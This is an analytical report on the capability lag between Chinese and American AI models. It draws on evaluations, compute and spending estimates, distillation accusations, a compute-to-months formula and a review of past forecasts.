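CAISI's earlier evaluations rank the models without estimating the gap in months. Its first study of DeepSeek, in 2025, found that the company's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. In July 2026, it found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release but also trailed the American frontier.

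British results for computer hacking are more favourable to the Chinese models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched an American model released five months before it.

The institute also ran the models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro got less far than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier. UK AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

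That improvement may not have lasted. UK AISI had seen some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability from two American models in April 2026, and warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat them. The next Chinese flagship, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came out in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the two institutes' joint test of the model. The Decoder reported that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at turning known software flaws into working attacks. The test used 41 flaws in one part of the Chrome browser, so it is weak evidence of hacking ability in general, let alone of other skills.

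Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes an index that averages about ten tests of economically useful work. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5 scored 50 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53. GLM-5.2 later scored 51 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. By late November 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the Chinese models with 47, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

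The gap grew from three points to five and then 18, but Artificial Analysis changed its tests over that period. Chinese models did worse on some of the new ones, including a test of how often a model invents facts, so Chinese scores from the three dates shouldn't be compared with each other. The gap on each date is more informative, and the latest is large enough that the new tests probably don't explain all of it.

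Another ranking gave the opposite impression only weeks earlier. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in October that the best Chinese model trailed by 3 percent on LiveBench, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, so DeepSeek's model missed about 14 percent more points than Anthropic's. Converting the 3 percent gap into months would require knowing how fast the leading scores rise.

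| Measure | Chinese or open-weight models tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| UK AISI, hacking | Open-weight models, January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | Open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
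| UK AISI, hacking | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, as reported by Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3, compared with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates in the table use such different methods that they show no clear trend within 2026. Over a longer period, the lag has probably shortened. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using outside data, found that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months.

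All these figures leave out models that developers have finished but not released. If an American company tests a model privately for three months and a Chinese one releases its model at once, the gap between their release dates is three months shorter than the real gap in capability.

### The newest Chinese models

Most of the evidence for the latest models' capability comes from their developers' own results. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in November 2026. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has 2.4 trillion parameters and that people outside Alibaba cannot download it, unlike earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba claimed that the model beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at programming, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Tom's Hardware wrote later that month that users seemed less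 impressed.

DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash in October and said the new version scored 77 on a programming test on which Claude Opus 5 scored 74, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*. In early November the company was testing a larger model, V4.1 Pro. One software developer found that DeepSeek's service now solved 32 of his 50 private tasks, up from 24 with the August version, 凤凰网 reported. His tasks are less likely to have leaked than a public benchmark, but 50 is a small sample and the model had not been officially released.

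Moonshot published results for its Kimi K3 model on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot's own results therefore put K3 either ahead of a leading American model or behind one, depending on the comparison.

### What changed after the money was spent

Alibaba's 380 billion yuan pledge and the National AI fund cannot have paid for the DeepSeek models that made China look like a serious competitor. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The fund dates from January 2025, and Alibaba made its pledge that February.

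The lag did not shrink in the following months either. In July 2025 the best Chinese model on Epoch's index was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, at 145.3 points, a little over two points behind xAI's Grok 4. In December the best Chinese score was still 145.3, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.0. The gap had roughly quadrupled over a period in which Alibaba spent about 60 billion yuan on capex.

Current model capability is weaker evidence against the spending than it looks, because a company has to buy and install chips, then train and test a model, before anyone can measure the result. If that takes a year, the record capital spending of mid-2026 will first show up in models released in mid-2027. Much of the new equipment also runs existing models for customers.

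Larger models have followed the money. Qwen3-235B had 235 billion parameters, Qwen3-Max had a trillion and Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion. Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion, is almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4. As with Wu Dao 2.0, parameter count is only a rough guide to training cost, but developers are unlikely to have built such models without more compute.

The frontier moves by 14 points a year, so Chinese developers must keep improving just to keep pace. China's strong position came too early for the 2025 pledges to have created it, but the timing doesn't show whether China could have held that position without them.

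### Whether the biggest spenders have the best models

ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba spend far more than the specialist developers but have rarely had the leading Chinese model. The Chinese models that CAISI rated most capable in late 2025 and spring 2026 came from Moonshot and DeepSeek. Zhipu had the leading open-weight model in June. Moonshot's K3 then ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index, where Moonshot was still the leading Chinese developer in late November. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, has also joined the leading group, though it has its own profits to draw on.

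Moonshot and DeepSeek have far fewer resources than some of their competitors. The $3.5 billion that Moonshot raised after K3's success would cover less than a month of Tencent's capex at its third-quarter rate. DeepSeek had about one-twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

Alibaba is the main exception. It had the highest Chinese score on Epoch's index in the second half of 2025, and it may lead again in programming if independent tests confirm its claims for Qwen4-Max. ByteDance is harder to assess because its most important models are closed, and the British and American institutes have concentrated on open-weight models.

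Total capex is a poor measure of what a company spends on its best model. Much of it supports the company's other businesses and cloud customers, and some of Alibaba's may have paid for equipment that its competitors used to train their models. The ranking shows that a big budget doesn't guarantee the best model, but a fair test of whether compute matters would compare how much compute each developer used for training.

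### What published training figures leave out

The best-known figure for the cost of a Chinese model is DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The amount of computation is credible. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, and V3 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, close to Epoch's estimate of 3.4 × 10^24.

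DeepSeek said its $5.6 million figure for V3 covered only the final training run. The figure excludes earlier research and experiments, staff, and the cost of buying the chips. The run used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which would have cost about $60 million at an illustrative $30,000 each. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, which excludes the cost of the base model. CNBC reported a cost of $4.6 million for Kimi K2 Thinking, but Moonshot said this was not an official figure and that research and experiments made the true cost hard to calculate.

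These sums cover only the computing for a single training run, so comparing them with the total AI budgets of American companies, as people often do, is misleading. Epoch's estimates of training compute allow a fairer comparison.

| Model | Release | Training compute (10^24 operations) | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 350 | 138.7 |
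| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500, speculative | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open-weight) | August 2025 | 4.9 | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66, speculative | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 15, speculative | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

R1 scored as well as Grok 3 with about one-ninetieth of the compute. Qwen3-Max used three times as much compute as a smaller Qwen model and scored the same, though the smaller model had the advantage of extra training in step-by-step reasoning. These comparisons show that compute alone doesn't determine a model's quality, but any one of these models might still improve with more compute.

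Published costs that cover only the initial training run are also becoming less complete, and now leave out most of the compute. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the initial run's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute would fall from 67 percent in early 2024 to 7 percent by late 2026, while the share used for post-training would rise from about 5 percent to 55 percent.

### Whether the lag grew with the American lead in spending

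The four largest American spenders plan about five times the capex of their Chinese counterparts in 2026. Although the difference in dollars widened, the lag in model capability did not grow every year, at least until the summer of 2026. Most measures put it at or below its earlier average.

The lag may have grown since then. Besides the 18-point gap on Artificial Analysis's index, Tom's Hardware forecasts that the lag could reach nine months, based on fewer rented chips and less access to the outputs of American models. In September, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of three to six months for open-weight models.

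The new American rule on remote access can't explain much of this gap, because developers had trained the ranked models before it took effect. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it can get fewer advanced chips, so any effect should appear in 2027. For now, the recent American jump explains the gap at least as well as a Chinese slowdown does, and larger American budgets may have contributed to that jump.

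### Efficient designs and shared research

The strongest alternative to spending as an explanation for gains in model capability is that Chinese developers have become better at doing more with the same chips. For example, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes (DeepSeek, 2026). The model also stores what it has already read so that it doesn't have to reprocess a long document for every new word. DeepSeek cut the fast memory needed for this store to a quarter of what the previous generation used.

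According to DeepSeek's own results, V4.1-Flash also beat the company's larger flagship, V4 Pro, which DeepSeek then began to withdraw. But Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* that early outside tests suggested a lower price for a given level of performance rather than a clear lead in capability.

Low prices are some evidence for the same explanation, though a company in a price war may sell below cost. UK AISI estimated that a long hacking test cost $1.19 with V4 Pro at DeepSeek's prices, against about $85 with a Claude model. CAISI found a smaller difference when it compared V4 Pro with a small American model of similar capability. Across seven tests, V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive, and it was cheaper on five.

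Developers spread these gains by publishing their research. Zhipu's GLM-5, for example, uses a method from DeepSeek that lets a model process only the most relevant parts of a long text. This sharing helps explain why four or five Chinese developers with very different budgets produce models of similar quality. It is a weaker explanation for the gap with America, because American developers read the same papers.

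Efficient models still need chips. DeepSeek's servers went down for about five hours in October 2026, and some experts blamed a lack of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. Developers also need spare compute to find better methods. Qian writes that shortages leave Chinese researchers less free to try new ideas, so cutting spending on chips could lead to fewer clever designs.

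### Training on the outputs of American models

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the replies, including any visible reasoning. This costs far less than developing the same abilities independently.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek training its models on the answers of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of fake accounts to collect millions of answers from Claude. During peer review of its R1 paper for *Nature*, DeepSeek denied training R1 on OpenAI's answers, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained some text written by OpenAI's models. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers reject the claim that distillation explains their progress.

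The accusations of distillation come from competitors, who are also best placed to see what happens on their own services. Even if the accusations are accurate, they don't show how much distillation helped. The lag behind American models is weak evidence either way. Distillation would cause a delay of some months, because a developer can't copy a model before it exists, but so would reading American papers or having fewer chips.

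Kimi K3's uneven results are more suggestive of distillation, which The Decoder raises as a possible reason for them. The model came close to the leading American models on general tests but was far behind at building software attacks. American developers try to stop their models from helping the public build such attacks, so there would be fewer answers to copy. But a developer that spent its own training budget mainly on office work and ordinary programming would get the same pattern.

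If distillation matters a great deal, Chinese progress depends partly on American spending. Chinese spending would then look very productive as long as American companies kept releasing better models and failed to stop others from distilling them. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026, and The Information has reported that DeepSeek is having trouble with such measures.

Selective benchmarks are a smaller part of the explanation. They can explain why DeepSeek's results for V4 Pro imply a lag of two months while CAISI found eight, but not why a country with perhaps a tenth of the world's AI compute is only eight months behind.

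### Which gains have lasted

Chinese models don't stay ahead of one another for long. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested in April 2026. Within about two months, GLM-5.2 was seven points ahead of it on Artificial Analysis's index, and in September DeepSeek replaced it with a smaller model. Releases like these come every few months, so a single one is weak evidence of a national breakthrough.

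The group's position has been more stable. Since the start of 2025, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek have each produced a model within about eight months of the frontier, and when one has slipped, another has usually taken its place. This is much better evidence of a lasting gain than R1 alone. Costs have also kept falling. DeepSeek reduced the memory its models need in V2 and again in V4.1, more than two years later.

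The models have also become more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the best Chinese models of summer 2026 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but a model that is seven months behind in 2026 can do far more paid work than one that was four months behind in early 2025.

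### What would show that spending drives progress

Comparing Chinese developers with one another is a more promising way to judge whether capability has followed spending than comparing China with America, because the Chinese developers all face the same American competitors and much the same defences against distillation. Comparing the two countries can't settle the question while both keep spending more.

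The rule on remote access will allow one such comparison, because Chinese developers have relied on rented American chips to different degrees. Tencent and ByteDance used them heavily, while DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips. If the companies that lose the most compute fall behind other Chinese developers on unpublished tests during 2027, compute will have mattered. If the ranking hardly changes, methods and talent will look more important. Releasing the H200s held in Hong Kong would allow a similar comparison, since some companies would gain many more chips than others.

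A lasting lead for the big spenders would also be good evidence that spending improves capability. If Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance ranked first among Chinese developers on CAISI's tests for at least two model generations, while rivals with equally efficient designs but less compute fell behind, money would be the most likely reason. One strong release, such as Qwen4-Max, would not be enough.

The most direct proof that extra compute made a model more capable would be for a developer to train the same design twice, once with several times the compute, and let outsiders test both versions on unpublished tasks. That would separate the effect of compute from that of a better method. If a Chinese model did something on such tests that no American model could yet do, its developer could not have copied that ability from an American model or picked a flattering benchmark, but the result might still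 be due more to a good idea than to a large budget.

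## How to use an announcement in a forecast

A forecaster can convert an announcement into model capability in two steps, first from money to computing power and then from computing power to months of lag. In the first step, the compute a developer adds is the smaller of two amounts:

- announced sum × realisation rate × share spent on compute ÷ price per unit of compute
- the units of compute the developer can obtain

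The second amount matters because chips are scarce.

### Filling in the compute formula

A forecaster should add only the part of an announced sum that is new spending. Alibaba's 380 billion yuan pledge averaged barely more per year than the company was already spending, so a forecaster who already expected that spending to continue should have added only a small part of the pledge.

The realisation rate here counts money spent or, for a fund, money invested, and it can exceed 1. The ranges below are judgements from the record so far, and most are based on only one or two cases.

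| Kind of announcement | Realisation rate | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| One-year guidance from a listed company | 1 to 3 | Tencent, 2026 |
| Multi-year company pledge for AI infrastructure | 0.9 to 1.5 | Alibaba, 2025 |
| Broad company pledge tied to a government campaign | 0.3 to 0.8 | Alibaba and Tencent, 2020 |
| Press report of a company's internal plan | 0.4 to 1.1 | ByteDance, 2026 |
| State fund | 0.05 to 0.5 | National AI fund; national fundraising totals |
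| Government target for an industry's output | None | No budget to measure against |

Alibaba would reach 1.5 if it kept up its recent pace until February 2028. Tencent could reach about 5 for 2026 if all its extra capex went to AI. But Tencent's promise was probably cautious, so 3 is a more sensible upper limit for the next promise.

The share spent on compute is well below 1, because capex also pays for land, buildings, power supply and ordinary servers. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated that AI servers accounted for 33 percent of Amazon's capital spending in 2024, 42 percent of Google's, 50 percent of Meta's and 55 percent of Microsoft's, and expected all four shares to rise in 2025. *Compute Forecast* is a supplement to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. Chinese companies don't publish the split, but 0.4 to 0.65 is a reasonable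 range for them. For a state fund, the share depends on which companies it backs. A model developer may spend most of its money on compute and a robot maker hardly any, so a range of 0.2 to 0.6 is little more than a guess.

Price is easiest to express per H100-equivalent (H100e). By Dean's estimates, American companies that bought mostly Nvidia chips paid $36,000 to $39,000 per H100e for AI servers in 2024, and would pay little more than $20,000 in 2025. Chinese buyers have not seen the same drop in prices. At September 2026 prices, Huawei's output for the year averages about $32,000 per H100e for the chips alone, and its best chip, the 950DT, costs about $75,000 per H100e. A range of $30,000 to $80,000 per H100e covers most of what a company in China might pay.

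Some published costs already include the building. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, cost about $79,000 per H100e by Epoch AI's estimates, a figure that covers the whole site. Anyone who uses it should set the share spent on compute to 1 to avoid counting the building twice.

The number of obtainable chips depends on the scarcest component. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a forecast by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, calculated that the manufacturer SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it made nothing else on its advanced lines. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing, but a finished chip also needs memory, which is why Epoch estimates only 1.5 million chips for 2026. A forecaster should start from the memory supply and use the die estimate only if memory stops being scarce.

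The limit for a single company is its share of the national chip supply. If you forecast Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance separately and add the results, you can easily count the same chips three times.

### From a compute shortfall to months

Suppose the compute used for frontier models grows by a factor of g each year, and a Chinese developer has 1/k of what the leader has today. The developer is then where the leader was some months ago. In m months the frontier grows by a factor of g^(m/12), so the lag is the value of m at which g^(m/12) equals k. Taking logarithms gives:

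months of lag = 12 × ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

The training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, a developer with half the leader's compute is about 5 months behind, and one with a tenth is about 17 months behind. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the annual growth factor is 4 to 6, so the lag for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is between 15 and 20 months.

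Better algorithms shorten the lag if both sides have them. If they cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third each year, the frontier's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the same shortfall in compute puts a developer less time behind. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms, which would make the growth 25-fold a year.

| Assumption | g | Twofold shortfall | Fivefold | Tenfold |
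|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone, training runs stop getting longer | 3.6 | 7 months | 15 months | 22 months |
| Compute alone, recent trend | 5 | 5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Algorithms also improve threefold a year | 15 | 3 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| Algorithms also improve fivefold a year | 25 | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |

The first row allows for a limit on the length of training runs, described in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Runs have been getting longer by a factor of 1.4 a year, but runs much longer than a year look unlikely. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from a factor of 5 a year to about 3.6, unless developers add chips faster.

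### Why the observed lag is shorter

China has about a seventh of America's AI compute. For a sevenfold shortfall, the formula gives a lag of 14 or 15 months on compute alone (g = 5) and 9 months with shared algorithms (g = 15). The observed lag has averaged seven months since 2023, and most estimates for 2026 are between four and eight months. The compute-only figure is roughly twice the lag that evaluators find, while the figure with shared algorithms is much closer.

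The choice of k matters even more than the choice of g. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 100 times as much compute as the 2025 Chinese models that have published compute estimates. A hundredfold shortfall would mean a lag of 20 months even with g = 15, and nearly three years with g = 5. The actual lag has been much shorter, so the size of the largest training run predicts it poorly.

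One reason is that a company with seven times the compute doesn't put seven times as much into its next model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that a country with less compute can still build competitive models because even American companies use only a fraction of their compute for training. They use much of the rest to serve customers and try out ideas. Distillation would also shorten the lag by saving compute, and rented foreign chips would shorten it by making the true shortfall smaller than the measured one.

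The formula's weakest assumption is that capex tracks training compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half for serving users. In 2024, most of its research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. In China, the share left for training may soon be smaller. IDC (2026), a market research firm, expects running models to account for more than 70 percent of demand for AI computing by 2027. If a company doubles its compute but halves the share it uses for training, its training compute stays the same and its lag shouldn't shrink.

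Epoch AI attributes only 40 to 48 percent of the growth in frontier training compute to a larger number of chips, depending on how many leading models it includes. Longer training runs account for about a third, and faster chips for most of the rest. A Chinese developer can therefore catch up a little without new money by training for longer on the chips it has, but only until its runs reach the practical limit on length that frontier developers also face.

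The assumption of shared algorithms is also doubtful. If a Chinese developer needed four times the compute to get the same result, as Liang Wenfeng estimated in 2024, a tenfold shortage of chips would have the effect of a fortyfold one. With g = 15, the lag would then be 16 months instead of 10. Chinese developers have probably closed much of that efficiency gap since, because otherwise they would be unlikely to be within eight months of the frontier.

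The third questionable assumption is steady growth. If American developers stop making their training runs larger for a year, Chinese developers can catch up in compute, but the formula will still assume that the largest American runs are growing. There is some evidence that such a pause happened in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger run than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though the estimate is very uncertain.

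g = 15 is the best default for estimating how a change in compute would change the lag. The estimate should start from the measured lag of about seven months, because the formula is more reliable for changes in the lag than for its level.

### When the money shows up in a model

A company that already has a building and power supply should release a model about 11 to 17 months after it pays for the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes one quarter between the sale of a chip and its first use. Dean projected training periods of about 7 to 11 months for frontier models that start training before 2027, and testing might add one to three months. The runs Dean projected for 2027 take only four or five months, but they mostly continue the training of an existing model. With a lag of 11 to 17 months, Tencent's record spending in the third quarter of 2026 would affect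 models released from the summer of 2027 to early 2028.

A new site takes much longer, because a gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch's *Trends in AI*. Money committed to one today may not produce a frontier model until the second half of 2029. A developer can release a model sooner by putting extra compute into post-training an existing one, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3, though that gain came more from better methods than from more chips.

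Frontier training runs keep growing in the meantime. If g is 5 and a developer buys just enough compute to match today's frontier run, the frontier run will be about 6.5 times as large by the time the developer releases a model 14 months later. Forecasters should therefore compare a new plan with what American companies will have at the release date, not at the announcement.

### A state fund and a company plan worked through

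The National AI fund is the simplest state plan to test. ByteDance's reported plan to spend up to $70 billion in 2026 is the largest company plan. The table shows estimates of what the fund might add by the end of 2027 and what ByteDance's 2026 spending might add.

| | National AI fund, low | National AI fund, high | ByteDance, low | ByteDance, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced sum | $8.2 billion | $8.2 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion |
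| Realisation rate | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 1.1 |
| Share spent on compute | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Price per H100e | $80,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| What the money could buy (H100e) | 1,200 | 82,000 | 150,000 | 1.7 million |
| Obtainable chips (H100e) | Not the limit | Not the limit | 180,000 | 670,000 |
| **Added compute (H100e)** | **1,200** | **82,000** | **150,000** | **670,000** |

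The low case assumes the fund will do little beyond its publicly known deals. The high case assumes it will invest half its money by the end of 2027. In the high case, receiving all 82,000 H100e would shorten the lag by about a month and a half for a developer that already had 200,000. If five such developers shared them equally, each would gain about 11 days. In the low case, one developer would gain less than a day.

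Even these figures overstate the fund's effect, because they count all the compute its money pays for, including compute that would have existed anyway. A state stake in a company as sought-after as DeepSeek mostly replaces another investor's money.

The low case assumes that ByteDance spends only the $30 billion reported in May and can get a fifth of Huawei's 2026 chip output. The high case assumes that it can get 35 percent of a larger pool, made up of Huawei's output, half as much again from other Chinese chipmakers, and the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. These shares are guesses, but they show that ByteDance is limited by money in the low case and by chips in the high case.

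In the high case, ByteDance would run out of chips to buy after spending about $31 billion in total, including buildings. That is close to its May budget. The increase from $30 billion to $70 billion would then add almost no compute unless the company outbid its rivals or found chips elsewhere. It is trying to find them at Qualcomm, from which it has agreed to buy millions of chips for AI agents, The Straits Times reported. If those chips can handle users' requests, ByteDance could free better ones for training, and its effective limit would be higher than the one in the table.

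To express the result in months, suppose ByteDance began 2026 with 400,000 H100e, a fifth of the estimated total in China. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million at the end of 2025 and that it planned to triple its compute budget in 2026. If its computing power also triples, OpenAI will have about 5.2 million. ByteDance would have 550,000 in the low case and 1.07 million in the high case, so OpenAI would have 9.5 or 4.9 times as much. With g = 15, ByteDance would lag by 10 months in the low case and 7 in the high case, compared with 11 if it had bought nothing.

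The high case adds more than four times as much compute as the low one but changes the lag by only three months. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of compute, even large errors in the budget have a fairly small effect, and a huge announcement should change a forecast much less than its headline figure suggests.

The reported 2 trillion yuan data-centre plan is more likely to be limited by chip supply. If a fifth of the money went on compute at $50,000 per H100e, it would buy about 1.2 million H100e, more than Huawei will make in 2026. The plan would probably take years to carry out, but its operators would compete with ByteDance for the same chips.

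### How earlier forecasts have done

*AI 2027* made the most specific predictions about Chinese compute. It predicted that in mid-2026 China would hold about 12 percent of the world's AI compute and its best developer would be about six months behind the leading American one. Most measurements of the lag are within two months of that prediction.

The 12 percent is harder to score because the result depends on how China's share is defined. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Customs data give about 10 percent. *Compute Forecast*, from the scenario project EU 2031, cites an estimate of 11.5 percent based on the ownership data, but measures the share in gigawatts of power instead of computing speed. That measure favours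 China because its chips do less work for each unit of electricity. The Horinger site gets about 480 H100e from a megawatt, and the largest American site gets roughly three times as much. As a forecast of computing power, 12 percent was probably a little high.

The political events in the *AI 2027* scenario have not happened. In the scenario, Beijing begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, and almost half of China's AI compute goes to a single collective led by one company. In fact, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others still compete, and state investors in DeepSeek's second round received no voting rights. A summary of *AI 2027* also describes a central data centre with millions of chips and a tenth of the world's AI compute in 2026. The Horinger site, by comparison, has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

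China's failure to centralise its compute matters for the next forecast because the AI Futures Project relied on centralisation to explain the short lag it predicted. Its article *Why America Wins* gives America five times China's compute but predicts that China will lag by only three to six months through 2028. It reasons that China will concentrate its chips in one project with a tenth of world compute, while the American leader has 15 to 20 percent. A shortfall of 1.5 to 2 times would give a lag of three to five months with g = 5. The lag has stayed close to the predicted range even though China did not concentrate its chips, so the forecast was nearly right although its reasoning was wrong. The article also observes that algorithms leak quickly between companies, which may better explain the short lag.

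Dean's supplement forecast the quantity of compute well. It predicted a world total of 18 million H100e in 2025, and Epoch estimates that companies had sold about 20 million by the end of the year, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Dean also expected the leading company to use an average of 1 million H100e during 2025, and Epoch's estimates for OpenAI rise from 386,000 at the start of the year to 1.74 million at the end. But Dean's forecast of a training run of 4 × 10^27 operations by February 2026 looks much too high, since that is eight times the largest publicly known run. Compute grew about as forecast, but companies seem to have used it for things other than a training run that large, which is more evidence that spending and training compute can diverge.

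RAND's May 2025 article predicted that Chinese models would be competitive but that the United States would keep an advantage in deploying AI widely and experimenting with it. Both predictions have held up. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though both scarce compute and low Chinese prices explain some of that gap. ChinaTalk published the same argument under the title *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, but Chinese AI has not matched America's so far.

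State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese developer will overtake American developers on a major leaderboard. That had not happened on LiveBench by October 2026 or on Artificial Analysis's index by late November. It could happen even if the underlying lag hardly changes, because a new model can briefly lead one ranking while its developer remains months behind on others.

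| Forecast | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: Chinese models about six months behind in mid-2026 | Right |
| AI Futures Project: China has about 12 percent of AI compute | Roughly right, depending on the measure |
| AI Futures Project: nationalisation and one central data centre | Wrong so far |
| AI Futures Project: lag of three to six months through 2028 | Slightly too short so far |
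| Dean: 18 million H100e worldwide in 2025 | Right |
| Dean: a training run of 4 × 10^27 operations by February 2026 | Probably wrong |
| RAND: competitive models, weaker deployment | Right |
| State of AI: a Chinese developer leads a major leaderboard | Not on LiveBench or Artificial Analysis |
| Epoch AI: Chinese developers prefer Western chips for training | Right so far |

Some forecasts can't be scored yet. Epoch's estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 can't be checked until final production figures are available. The Council on Foreign Relations' warning about exports of three million H200s to China can't be tested because sales have not reached that scale.

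The forecasts that extended existing trends in compute or capability did better than those that depended on Beijing changing its policy. If an announcement assumes an unprecedented national effort, this is a reason to give it little weight until construction is visible, although the sample is small and several of the forecasts come from the same group.

### What should move a forecast most

The estimates below start from a lag of seven months and use g = 15. They assume China will have about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2026, which is the previous year's estimated total plus Huawei's output. Changes in compute should affect released models only after about a year. Current estimates of the lag differ by up to four months, so evaluators would struggle to detect a change of less than one month.

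1. **Independent results on unpublished tests.** These measure the outcome itself. If a careful evaluation finds that the best Chinese model is 11 months behind, a forecaster who had expected seven should move about halfway, to nine. A second evaluation with different tasks that agreed would justify moving most of the rest. A developer's own benchmarks deserve a move of a few weeks at most.

2. **A near-frontier model trained from the start on Chinese chips.** If chips now used mainly for running models proved good for training too, the supply of training chips could double, which would be worth up to three months. The details matter. DeepSeek reportedly used Huawei chips for some of V4's training, but Huawei didn't specify the stage, as Tech Buzz China points out. Using them only for fine-tuning would justify almost no change.

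3. **Large legal exports of Nvidia chips.** The three million H200s in the Council on Foreign Relations' scenario would roughly double the compute in China and shorten the lag by about three months. Releasing the 600,000 in Hong Kong would shorten it by a little less than one.

4. **The growth of American compute.** If the leading American developers triple their compute in a year while Chinese ones only double theirs, the lag should grow by almost two months. Forecasters who follow only Chinese announcements will miss this.

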